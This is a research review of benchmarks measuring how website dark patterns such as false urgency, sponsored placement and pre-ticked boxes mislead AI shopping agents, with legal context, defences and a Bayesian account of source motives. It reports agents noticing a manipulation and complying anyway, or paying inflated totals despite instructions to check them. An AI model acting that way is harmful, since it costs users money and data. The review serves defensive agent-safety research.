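The method also affects which types turn up. For their tests, Cuvin and colleagues collected 100 real examples in a study published in 2025. They sent agents to websites with ordinary tasks, had a model flag suspicious designs, and had people confirm them. The mix is almost the reverse of the one in 2019:

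| Type | Share of 1,818 instances (Mathur and colleagues) | Share of 100 examples (Cuvin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 1% | 45% |
| Urgency, including scarcity | 64% | 4% |
| Misdirection | 15% | 19% |
| Social proof | 18% | 6% |
| Obstruction | 2% | 5% |
| Forced action | Under 1% | 21% |

Neither column reliably represents the web. The 2019 program was good at finding standard phrases such as "only 3 left". Cuvin and colleagues were looking for test material, not trying to estimate how common each type is. Their paper also cites the 2019 study among those that found dark patterns on a majority of sites, but that study found them on 11%.

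For a shopping agent, the 11% figure is more relevant, though it is old and is a minimum. An agent sent to cancel a subscription will probably encounter a dark pattern.

### What the law forbids

If manipulation is hard to define, an agent might rely on the law, which at least has written definitions, and treat a design as suspect only when it is illegal.

The main EU law on these practices is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It forbids misleading claims, misleading omissions and aggressive selling by any trader that targets EU consumers, wherever the trader is based. Its blacklist includes falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to get an immediate decision, so false countdown clocks are illegal. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 entitles customers to a refund if a trader charged them for an extra through a pre-ticked box.

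A newer law, the Digital Services Act, bans deceptive interfaces in broader terms. But the ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the text article by article. Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. An annex would list designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to it without new legislation. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

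According to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026), the annex covers ten designs. They include false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Other articles of the draft would stop free trials from turning into paid plans unless the customer actively accepts, and would require online cancellation in a few clicks. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year (cited in Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026).

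None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a digital rights group, says the proposal addresses AI agents that act for people. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well in that area.

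In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in general terms and doesn't mention dark patterns. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms, obtain the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

The law gives an agent some clear cases, such as false urgency and pre-ticked extras, but it works less well as a general test. Article 10 itself uses the word "manipulate", so courts would have to settle much of what philosophers still dispute about its meaning. A design can also be lawful in one country and banned in another. The 2024 subscription sweep covered 26 countries but, according to Silicon Republic's *FTC study finds ‘dark patterns’ across majority of sites and apps*, did not report whether any of the practices broke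 the law.

An agent often can't verify the fact that makes a design illegal. For example, a notice that only two fryers are left is unlawful if the shop has two hundred, but the page would look the same if the notice were true and lawful.

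## How often designs aimed at people mislead agents

If an agent can't tell a false stock notice from a true one, it matters how easily such notices change what it does. To measure this, researchers put dark patterns on test pages, send agents there on ordinary tasks, and count the runs in which the agent does what the pattern's designer would want. The rates vary widely between tests, and most published figures are for models from 2025 or earlier.

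### DECEPTICON

DECEPTICON, the test by Cuvin and colleagues, has 700 tasks. For 600 of them, AI models generated the website and its dark pattern, based on designs that earlier researchers had documented on real sites. People then checked the models' output and discarded almost 70% of it. The other 100 tasks use saved copies of real pages. A typical task is to buy a bouquet for under $30 on a page where premium shipping is already selected. Every task could be finished without falling for the dark pattern, and the agent had 15 steps to do it.

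The researchers scored whether the agent reached the user's goal separately from whether the dark pattern worked. For example, if an agent buys the right bouquet but adds a vase the user didn't ask for, it has reached the goal and the dark pattern has also worked.

The researchers ran six agents ten times on every task. On the generated sites, the four agents that shared a simple harness fell for the dark pattern in 71% to 79% of runs. Two ready-made agents did somewhat better, at 60% and 68%. On the real pages, the range was 55% to 71%. The researchers also recruited 200 people and gave them the same instructions, with no warning about dark patterns. These participants fell for 31% of the generated patterns and 33% of the real ones.

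Each generated site also had a control version without the dark pattern. On these control versions, the agents reached the goal in at least 98.7% of runs and never produced the outcome the pattern was meant to cause. The failures therefore came from the dark patterns, not from clicking errors or tasks that were too hard.

The six types of dark pattern differed a good deal on the generated sites:

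| Type | Agents that fell for it (lowest and highest of six) | People who fell for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 50% to 86% | 55% |
| Urgency | 50% to 88% | 23% |
| Misdirection | 47% to 66% | 23% |
| Social proof | 60% to 94% | 18% |
| Obstruction | 86% to 100% | 44% |
| Forced action | 46% to 72% | 34% |

The gap between people and agents was widest for social proof. People mostly ignored messages about what other customers were buying, while five of the six agents followed them in close to 90% of runs or more. The gap was narrowest for sneaking, where the best agent did slightly better than people. Cuvin and colleagues suspect that agents are vulnerable because their training makes them follow instructions readily, but they did not test this.

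The agents' written reasoning showed three common failures. Some agents missed the pattern, for instance by checking out with a donation that the site had added to the cart. Others trusted it. One agent, choosing between two air fryers that both cost $882.90, picked the one the page described as reduced from $1,669.99. Others reasoned incorrectly. When a form asked whether the user opposed *not* allowing the company to share their data, one agent called the wording deceptive, correctly worked out that "oppose not allowing" means "allow", and answered yes anyway.

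More suspicion could have helped only the agent that trusted the discount, because the agent that answered the form already distrusted the page.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

In DECEPTICON, more capable models fell for dark patterns more often. Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-VL model, and the share of runs in which the dark pattern worked rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. Longer reasoning had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fell for 37.6% of the patterns with a limit of 256 tokens and 71.2% with a limit of 16,384. OpenAI's o3 got neither better nor worse with more reasoning.

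Gemini made its mistake with the air-fryer pop-up under the long limit, which let it return to the sales pitch after closing it. Under the short limit, it dismissed the same pop-up as "classic marketing" and chose a different fryer.

The trend is probably less alarming than it looks, because a weak agent can avoid a dark pattern by getting stuck, as LLaMA 4 Maverick may have done in TRAP. The smallest Qwen model reached the user's goal in only 11.7% of runs and the pattern worked in 38.5%, so at least 49.8% of runs ended with neither outcome. By the same calculation, the figure for Gemini with the short limit is at least 46%.

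Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, looked at this directly. They built TrickyArena, a set of four websites (a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal) with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off. They ran six agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 88 combinations of a task and a single pattern. On average the agents fell for the pattern 41% of the time, but the average conceals a large spread:

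| Agent | Fell for the pattern | Finished the task without falling for it | Failed the task without falling for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| BrowserUse | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 16% | 38% |
| VisualWebArena | 31% | 13% | 56% |
| WebArena | 15% | 18% | 67% |
| Agent-E | 12% | 22% | 66% |

The third column shows the result a user wants, and the agents hardly differ on it. The agents at the bottom of the table were safer mostly because they accomplished less. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 runs in which these agents had avoided the pattern but failed the task. In most of them, the agent had stalled at an obstacle or given up before the trick could affect it. The agent had avoided the trick on purpose in only a minority of the runs.

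All six agents used the same model, so the table also shows how much the harness matters. The model matters too. In three of the harnesses, agents fell for 66% of the patterns when running Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51% with GPT-4o.

Real pages often use several dark patterns at once, and some that had no effect alone worked when combined with others. BrowserUse ignored a political advert on the news site when the advert was the only dark pattern. When three pop-up windows were also active, it opened several of them at once, clicked around behind them without a clear plan, and ended up pressing the advert's "donate now" button. Nothing in the recording suggests that the advert persuaded it.

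### Do agents do worse than people?

*DECEPTICON* suggests that agents are about twice as easy to manipulate as people. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found no detectable difference between agents and people in *SusBench*. They used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 live websites, including Amazon and eBay, as the pages loaded. Their 313 tasks covered nine types of pattern. They tested five agents and 29 people, 25 of whom believed the patterns came from the websites themselves. The people avoided 67.5% of the patterns, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%.

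People and agents also had trouble with the same types of design. They usually resisted the obvious ones, avoiding 93% of fake popularity messages and 90% of confirmshaming. They did worse on the subtle ones, avoiding trick wording 45% of the time, preselected options 29% and hidden information 11%. The test for hidden information was strict, because anyone who never clicked to reveal an extra fee counted as misled, including people who might have paid it willingly.

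People fell for about a third of the patterns in both studies, but the results for agents differed. GPT-5, for example, fell for 71% of the patterns on DECEPTICON's generated sites and 32% of those in SusBench. Several differences between the tests could explain this gap, but neither study tried to separate their effects.

The most important difference between the benchmarks is probably what the manipulative pattern interferes with. In SusBench's example of fake social proof, the message accompanies a free trial offer unrelated to the task, so an agent trying to finish the task will decline it. DECEPTICON includes tasks such as buying the "best" air fryer, where the agent has to decide what "best" means and a claim about popularity looks like relevant evidence. Agents seem good at declining offers unrelated to their task, but poor at discounting bad reasons when the task requires them to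 choose.

SusBench also tested a different mix of patterns. Its nine types don't include obstruction, which worked on agents most often in DECEPTICON. Three of the five SusBench agents used Browser Use, the same harness as the least susceptible agent in DECEPTICON.

DECEPTICON's method may also have favoured patterns that work on agents. While generating each site, the researchers had an agent attempt the task and used the result to make the pattern harder to avoid, though only once per task to limit this bias. The bias can't fully explain why agents did worse than people, because agents also did much worse on the saved copies of real pages.

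So agents are not generally worse than people at resisting dark patterns, but they probably are when the user has left a choice open and the page gives a bad reason for picking one option.

Some of the agents' weaknesses have no human counterpart. Two of the SusBench agents saw only screenshots, and they avoided 66% of pop-up adverts. The three that also received a list of the page's elements avoided at least 93%, apparently because the list included close buttons that were faint on the screen. The screenshot-only agents did better with adverts disguised as ordinary buttons, avoiding 84% of them, while the other three avoided between 45% and 69%. In some cases the harness had drawn a box around the button and left the small word "Advertisement" outside it.

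### Avoiding a trick without noticing it

An agent may avoid a manipulative design without recognising it. Tang and colleagues gave six agents one task for each of 16 dark patterns, then examined both their actions and their reasoning. All six avoided the patterns based on urgency, scarcity, social proof and shaming, but none explicitly recognised more than six of the 16. GPT-4o avoided an emotional appeal because it was "selecting the first item with a reasonable price", a habit that would work badly in a shop that lists its worst offer first.

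Noticing a manipulative design didn't reliably protect agents either. In one task, the box for consenting to data sharing was already ticked. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noticed the tick and concluded that the box needed no further action. In another, the site had slipped a duplicate item into the cart, and Claude 3.7 noticed it but checked out anyway. Tang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards finishing the task and rarely penalises finishing it carelessly.

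Two of the agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, also stopped and asked the user when an action looked sensitive. Operator avoided 11 of the patterns by itself and asked about the other five, so it never fell for one outright.

To see what a human supervisor adds, the researchers recruited 22 people. Each did eight of the tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight, and could stop it. Supervisors avoided the pattern more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The paper's count of 14 improvements is correct only if ties are included. The gains were largest where people working alone were careless, as with preselected settings, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%.

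Part of this improvement came from people abandoning the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. These people avoided the dark pattern but didn't get the trash bags.

The supervisors scored lowest on the five patterns that Operator had stopped to ask about. They avoided forced registration only 25% of the time and hidden information 33%. Supervisors also reported noticing fewer dark patterns than people working alone did, because they watched the agent and missed the rest of the page. One said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." An agent that asks the user may therefore be passing the decision to someone who knows less about the page than it does.

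### Newer models

All these agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier. In results from 2026, agents are noticeably better at resisting crude tricks but have improved much less against subtle ones.

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models in a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, though Claude Opus never did. If each model had the same number of runs, the other eight averaged about 42%. Outside experiments, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported that AI bots were steering shoppers to shops that scammers had created.

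*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 strongly resisted pop-ups and banners in a test with 45 shopping tasks and seven deceptive designs. The agent did badly when the deception was in the transaction itself. It consistently missed links that the researchers had altered to lead elsewhere, and it paid totals that they had raised to 120% of the correct amount. An inflated total is closer to fraud than to persuasion, but the agent could have caught it by adding up the items. Purchases at the wrong price still counted as completed tasks under the usual measure.

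*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine purpose-built online marketplaces whose operators want to sell some products more than others. Each task had exactly one product that best met the user's request. Agents did every task in a neutral version of the marketplace and in a version that used eight common ways of steering customers, including sponsored placement, biased ranking, costs revealed late and scarcity messages. The products, prices and features were the same in both. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the steering version.

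That standard is demanding, since choosing a usable laptop counts as a failure if a better one was for sale, but the agents had shown in the neutral version that they could find the better one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the main comparison, fell from 91.0% to 53.8% with little reasoning.

Li and colleagues also tested each kind of steering separately. With none of them, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product every time in the general shop. Sponsored placement alone cut this to 63%, biased ranking to 75%, and late-appearing costs to 83%. The other five, which included scarcity messages and social proof, each lowered it by 2 to 10 percentage points. The order of the products misled this model far more often than the countdown clocks that most people think of as manipulation. Researchers at MIT Media Lab likewise found, in more than 80,000 shopping runs with 17 agents, that order, ratings,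 prices and psychological nudges strongly influenced the agents' choices.

Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. The agent then looked at it in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from 0.

In these marketplaces, unlike in DECEPTICON, larger models did better, and so did models that reasoned for longer. With all eight kinds of steering active in the general shop, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in 52% of runs at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort. The whole reason may be that the models are newer, but the requests are also different. An agent asked for the lightest laptop under $1,000 can check each product against those criteria, and it checks more when it reasons for longer. If the user just asks for "the best air fryer", the agent has no such criteria, and longer reasoning may only give the sales pitch more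 influence.

When the catalogue grew to 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in 90% of runs in the neutral version. With the steering, it did not find the best product in any of 50 runs, even at high effort. In each of those runs, it stopped on the first page of results and bought something acceptable.

### Warnings, detectors and checks

The simplest defence is to warn the agent. Cuvin and colleagues added definitions and examples of dark patterns to their agents' instructions and told them to avoid the elements involved. This reduced the patterns' effect by 12% on average. Ersoy and colleagues tried increasingly detailed warnings on two tasks. The most effective warning gave step-by-step instructions for avoiding the pattern on the page, which a developer could write only by knowing the pattern in advance. Even with these instructions, agents fell for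 the pattern 43% of the time, about a third less often than with no warning.

The other defence that Cuvin and colleagues tested worked better than a warning. A second model checked each page for a dark pattern and flagged the element the agent should avoid. This reduced the effect of dark patterns by 28.6% on average. Agents also reached the user's goal in 58% of runs, compared with 43% after a warning and 23% with no defence.

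Both defences worked best against urgency and social proof, which are easy to see. They worked much less well against misdirection, where the misleading text looks like any other part of the page, and against patterns that take several steps to get around. Sometimes an agent identified the pattern and went along with it anyway, reasoning that the task required it. Similarly, when Shi and colleagues told agents to check that the total matched the items, shipping and tax before paying, and to stop if it didn't, GPT-5.1 kept paying the inflated totals.

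Procedures that make the agent check its own decision look more promising. Li and colleagues built a harness that has the agent establish exactly what the user wants before browsing and verify its choice before buying. In the large catalogue, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 0% to 80%. It helped Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, very little, and that model still found the best product in only 4% of runs on the smaller shop.

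The harness works without a judgment about whether the marketplace is honest, which is an advantage because that judgment often wouldn't help. Sponsored placement misled GPT-5.6 Sol in more than a third of runs without changing any facts about the products, so an agent could have correctly judged every claim on the page to be true and still bought the wrong product. The agent that saw through the double negative still gave away the user's data. Designs that aren't aimed at models can still mislead them, so an agent needs protection from these designs even on sites it has good reason to believe.

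## What a site's manipulation says about its claims

A shop with a fake countdown clock has told its customers something false. It seems natural to wonder whether the star rating and the returns policy on the same page are false too. The reasoning behind that suspicion goes roughly like this:

1. The site manipulates its visitors.
2. A site that manipulates its visitors puts its own interest above theirs.
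3. Sources that put their own interest first mislead people more often.
4. The site's claims therefore deserve less belief.

All of this is plausible, and the conclusion is probably true of many sites. But an agent also needs to know which claims to believe less, and by how much.

### Why a speaker's motives matter

A good deal of theory supports the claim that selfish sources mislead more often. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that differing interests are a bigger risk than honest error when we believe other people. Others are mistaken about as often as we are and know things we don't, so if honest error were the only risk, it might be best to believe everyone. But while a listener wants to hear something true and relevant, a speaker wants to produce an effect, such as a sale, and does best by choosing the words most likely to produce it, whether or not they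 are true.

Selfish speakers can still be honest. Sperber and colleagues note that when the truth would serve a speaker as well as a falsehood, including in its effects on the speaker's reputation, the truth is generally easier to manage. For example, a shop with a good fryer gains little by making up its wattage. Sperber (2013) goes further in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, arguing that speakers are honest largely because their listeners are on guard. On that view, one would expect shops to be more careful with prices than with stock notices.

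Being on guard is different from being distrustful. Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, and compare it to walking down a crowded street. People walk close to strangers without worrying because they monitor where everyone is going, and they watch more carefully when someone looks distracted or aggressive. Sperber and colleagues also object to some psychologists' view that people trust by default and turn critical only when something seems wrong, because people would already have to be watching in order to notice. An agent likewise needs to apply some scrutiny to every page to find out which ones are suspicious.

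### Reasoning backwards from a recommendation

Oktar and colleagues, in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Suppose a speaker can recommend various actions, such as buying one fryer or another. For each action a, L(a) is what the listener gains and S(a) is what the speaker gains. The speaker's benevolence, λ, runs from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker then values the action at:

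J(a) = λ × L(a) + (1 − λ) × S(a)

In words, the speaker weighs the listener's gain by benevolence and its own gain by the remainder.

Suppose the review page on the air-fryer errand can recommend one of two fryers. In this invented example, one is worth 10 points to the reader and pays the page no commission, while the other is worth 4 points to the reader and pays the page 6. If λ, the weight on the reader's benefit, is 0.2 and the commission gets the remaining 0.8, the better fryer scores 2 and the commission fryer scores 5.6, so the page recommends the worse product. If λ is 0.8, the scores are 8 and 4.4, and the page recommends the better one.

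Real speakers are less predictable than that, so the model gives each possible recommendation u a probability:

P(u) ∝ exp(β × Σ J(a) × π(a | u))

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", Σ sums over all actions, and π(a | u) is the chance that a trusting listener takes action a after hearing u. β sets how reliably the speaker chooses whatever benefits the speaker most. The speaker is therefore most likely to say whatever would lead a trusting listener to take the action the speaker values most.

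A vigilant listener knows this and reasons backwards:

P(L | u) ∝ P(u | L, S, λ) × P(L) × P(S) × P(λ)

The listener considers how likely the speaker would be to recommend this fryer if it were good and if it were poor, then combines that with earlier beliefs about the fryer, the commission and the speaker's benevolence. If the speaker would have recommended the fryer either way because of the commission, the recommendation is hardly any evidence that the fryer is good. Oktar and colleagues call this "explaining away" the advice.

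They tested whether people reason like this by asking 626 American adults to judge recommendations of a credit card, a house or a medical treatment. In the credit card version, the advice came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who stood to earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Larger bonuses made people think less of the card, but the effect was weaker when they thought the adviser cared about them. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.94 or higher in all three versions.

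This result is weaker evidence for the full model than it seems, because a much simpler rule, the speaker's benevolence minus the incentive, explained about as much of the variation in people's answers. A second experiment, with 555 people, therefore aligned the speaker's reward with the listener's. For instance, the speaker and listener now split the credit card bonus equally. A larger bonus then made people trust the recommendation more, as the full model predicts, whereas the simpler rule predicts that they would trust it less.

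### Opening hours and stock counts

The experiment with shared rewards points to a flaw in the argument from manipulation. A fake stock count is evidence that a shop has a low λ, but a low λ distorts only claims where the shop's interests differ from its customers'. An owner who invents stock counts still wants customers to arrive while the shop is open, so even a completely selfish owner has good reason to state the opening hours correctly.

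A fake stock count is therefore a reason to doubt the claims that the shop could profit from getting wrong. Some claims on the fryer shop's page might sort as follows:

| Claim | What the shop gains if the claim is false | Extra doubt after a fake stock count |
|---|---|---|
| "Open 9 to 6" | Nothing, and it loses customers | Almost none |
| "$89" | Some clicks, until the checkout shows the total | Little, if the agent checks the total |
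| "Holds 5 litres" | Some sales, but also some returns | Some |
| "Rated 4.8 by 2,000 buyers" | Sales, with little risk that anyone finds out | A lot |

The broader suspicion has some basis, though, because an agent can't always tell which claims serve the site. For example, a review page's statement that a certain fryer has been discontinued looks like neutral news, but it steers buyers toward the other nine, on which the page earns commission.

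Vigilance covers a site's competence as well as its motives. The shop may want to give its hours correctly and still have them wrong because nobody has updated the page since last winter. An agent should judge competence by other signs, such as the date of the last update.

### Who is responsible for the trick

The argument treats a website as one person with one set of motives, but the people who add the manipulation may not be responsible for the claims the agent wants to check. For example, the fryer's stated capacity probably comes from the manufacturer, while someone in marketing chose the countdown clock.

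Some manipulation comes from outside the company that runs the site. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur et al.) traced messages about other customers' activity to 22 outside suppliers, whose code appeared on 1,066 of the roughly 11,000 shops studied. Most of these suppliers also offered other features, so a shop could have installed their code without intending to deceive anyone.

Some shop owners knowingly deceive customers. Boost, one supplier, had a page titled "Fake it till you make it" that explained how it could help shops create fake orders. Beeketing, the most common supplier, had a plug-in that let shops enter made-up sales figures, and Shopify temporarily removed the plug-in. An agent can learn a good deal about an owner whose shop entered its own false sales, but less if the shop only used the plug-in's default settings. The agent may not be able to tell from the site which of these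 happened.

On news sites, it is clearer that different people write the articles and the adverts. Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Paid to Look Like Truth*, collected adverts from 450 news sites over five months and looked for ones that led to deceptive advertorials, which are sales pages disguised as journalism. Just over a third of the sites carried such adverts, including The Guardian and CNN. Two advertising networks, Taboola and Outbrain, delivered about 95% of them, and publishers often can't fully control which adverts appear on their pages. An agent shouldn't trust The Guardian's reporting less because of a miracle-pillow advert beside it, since the network chose the advert and the reporter didn't.

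The publisher did choose the network, so the advert is some evidence about the publisher's standards. It just isn't much evidence about the article.

On the page the advert links to, by contrast, the same people produced both the manipulation and the claims. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found seven sites for weight-loss products with identical comment threads, including the order and times of the comments. One "author", with the same name and photograph, had published on at least 11 such sales domains. An agent that discovers this should stop believing what the page says about the product, because the fake customers and the claims are part of the same sales pitch.

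### How much one sign should change

Suppose an agent starts with a 10% chance that a site is unreliable, meaning that it often misstates the things the user cares about. The agent then finds either a dark pattern or hidden text addressed to AI systems. All the numbers here are invented. Say that dark patterns appear on 80% of unreliable sites and 50% of reliable ones, and that hidden text appears on 5% of unreliable sites and 0.1% of reliable ones. Out of 10,000 sites, this gives:

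| Sign | Unreliable sites with it (of 1,000) | Reliable sites with it (of 9,000) | Chance that a site with the sign is unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark pattern | 800 | 4,500 | 800 in 5,300, or about 15% |
| Hidden text for AI systems | 50 | 9 | 50 in 59, or about 85% |

Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratio gives the same answer faster. The ratio for a dark pattern is 80 to 50, or 1.6, so the odds become 1.6 to 9. The ratio for hidden text is 5 to 0.1, or 50, so the odds become 50 to 9.

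A dark pattern is a weak sign that a site is unreliable because so many reliable sites use them too. If half of reliable sites use dark patterns, unreliable sites can be at most twice as likely to use them. This matters for agents that deal with subscriptions, since officials in 2024 found possible dark patterns at about three quarters of the sellers they examined. If a tenth of those sellers were unreliable, at least 73% of the reliable ones must have had them too, and the unreliable ones could be at most about 1.4 times as likely to have them.

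Hidden text could plausibly be much stronger evidence than a countdown clock. Clocks help both honest and dishonest shops sell goods, but an honest shop has little use for instructions that only a machine will read. The 85% chance that a site with hidden text is unreliable depends heavily on how rare such text is on reliable sites. If it appeared on 1% of them instead of 0.1%, perhaps because strangers had planted it in the comments, the chance would fall to about 36%.

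The absence of a sign is also evidence. In this example, a site without a dark pattern has only about a 4% chance of being unreliable, down from 10%. The absence of hidden text is less useful, even though hidden text is the stronger sign when a site does use it. A site without hidden text still has an almost 10% chance of being unreliable, because 950 of the 1,000 unreliable sites don't use it.

An agent also has to avoid counting the same evidence more than once. If a page has a countdown clock, a stock warning and a pushy upgrade offer, multiplying the odds by 1.6 for each sign gives a 31% chance that the shop is unreliable, but this is correct only if each sign is separate evidence. *Dark Patterns at Scale* lists all three among the features that Beeketing offered, so they may reflect one decision to install one plug-in. In that case, the chance should stay much closer to 15%.

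Specific signs are probably more useful than "has a dark pattern". For instance, a countdown clock that restarts whenever the page reloads should be stronger evidence that a site's claims are unreliable than just any countdown clock, because it shows every visitor a false deadline.

### What researchers have measured

No published study seems to have compared how often dark patterns appear on fraudulent and honest shops, so we don't know how much more common, if at all, fake countdown clocks are on fraudulent ones. The closest evidence, mostly about adverts and news sites, suggests that common kinds of manipulation are weak signs that a site is untrustworthy.

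Zeng, Kohno and Roesner come closest to measuring a ratio in *Bad News*. In January 2020, they collected adverts from popular news sites and from sites known for hoaxes, conspiracy theories and other false content. They counted adverts as problematic if they promoted such things as dubious supplements, investment pitches or sales pages disguised as articles. On article pages, 44 of the top 100 news sites showed at least one problematic advert, as did 42 of the top 100 misinformation sites. Misinformation sites were therefore about 0.95 times as likely as news sites to show one, so seeing one would barely change a 10% suspicion that a site spreads misinformation.

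On home pages, problematic adverts were more common on the news sites than on the misinformation sites (43 against 24), partly because 29 of the misinformation sites had no adverts there. Many adverts failed to load for the researchers' software, so the real numbers are probably higher for both groups.

The two groups differed much more in which company supplied their adverts than in whether they carried a bad advert. In the full collection of several thousand sites, content.ad supplied 11% of the adverts on misinformation articles and 0.4% of those on news articles. These are shares of adverts, not sites, so an agent couldn't use them as a likelihood ratio. But they suggest that a specific sign, such as who supplied the adverts, can be informative even when a general one, such as the presence of a bad advert, is not.

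Other studies linked bad adverts to bad sites. Zeng, Wei and colleagues report that problematic political adverts, such as fake polls that collect email addresses, were more common on partisan and low-quality news sites. *Who Funds Misinformation?* (2022) found clickbait adverts more often on fake news sites than on real ones, though the fake sites also carried adverts from legitimate companies. Zeng and colleagues suspected that the difference might be larger among less popular sites, where they hadn't checked the adverts by hand. An agent that follows search results to obscure pages may land on such sites.

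Two older studies tested signs of accuracy directly. Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, compared 100 web pages about fever in children with authoritative medical advice. A page's accuracy did not correlate with whether it carried advertising or named an author with medical credentials. It did correlate with an organisation's domain, a copyright notice and the HONcode logo, which stands for a code of conduct for health websites. Frické and Fallis (2004), in *Indicators of accuracy for answers to ready reference questions on the internet*, did a similar test with simple factual questions. The absence of advertising again did not indicate accuracy, but the pattern of links between sites did.

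These results are more than twenty years old, and a sign can become less useful once people know about it. A copyright notice is easy to copy, so it would soon stop indicating reliability if unreliable sites learned that agents looked for it. Links from other sites are harder to fake, but it is still possible.

For shops, the evidence is only indirect. *Dark Patterns at Scale* found that dark patterns were more common on popular shops, and a shop that never delivers is unlikely to stay popular for long. But popular shops may have used more dark patterns because they had more money to spend on marketing software. Crime Stoppers Victoria's consumer advice page *Dark Pattern or Scam?* likewise says that dark patterns usually appear on legitimate websites selling real products, whereas a scammer may have no product at all, but it gives no figures.

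On this evidence, an agent that finds an ordinary dark pattern should doubt claims that benefit the shop slightly more, and barely change its other beliefs about the shop.

### Whether models take motives into account

An agent can follow this advice only if its AI model can work out what a source has to gain and discount the source's claims accordingly. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments, two of which used the model by Oktar and colleagues as the standard. They tested AI models from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

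In the first experiment, two copies of an AI model estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones were in a picture. The second copy then saw either the first copy's advice or its actual answer, which the second had supposedly spied on. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both changed their estimates more in response to the spied answer than to the advice, which is sensible because advice can be an attempt to mislead. They also changed their estimates more when the copies were cooperating than when they were competing. But when Wu and colleagues had the models reason step by step, the models generally gave both kinds of information much more weight than people do.

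The second experiment used the short stories about credit cards, houses and medicine. Wu and colleagues asked each AI model how benevolent each adviser was, how attractive the incentive was, and how good the recommended option was. They put the first two answers into the formula and checked whether its result matched the third. For the leading models that didn't use extended reasoning, the correlations were high:

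| AI model | Correlation with the formula |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 |

DeepSeek-R1's average combines two very different results. When the story addressed the recommendation to the model itself, the correlation was 0.79. When the model was helping a user who had received the recommendation, the correlation was −0.14, so the model was effectively ignoring who gave the advice and what they stood to gain. This difference matters for agents because a shopping agent is always working for a user.

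In the third experiment, the researchers removed the brand names from transcripts of 300 real sponsorship messages in YouTube videos. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B how trustworthy the channel was, how much it gained from the deal and how good the product was. The correlations with the formula fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Sponsored videos are among the clearest cases of paid recommendation an agent will meet, yet these models' opinions of the products had little to do with their own judgements of the channel's motives.

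Wu and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to the channel's intentions and incentives. This helped somewhat. The best correlation rose to 0.31, for GPT-4o, and the improvement was statistically significant in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

These correlations measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether the model is right about the product. A model could score badly for a good reason, such as judging the product by how much the presenter seemed to know about it, a factor the formula doesn't include. Wu and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

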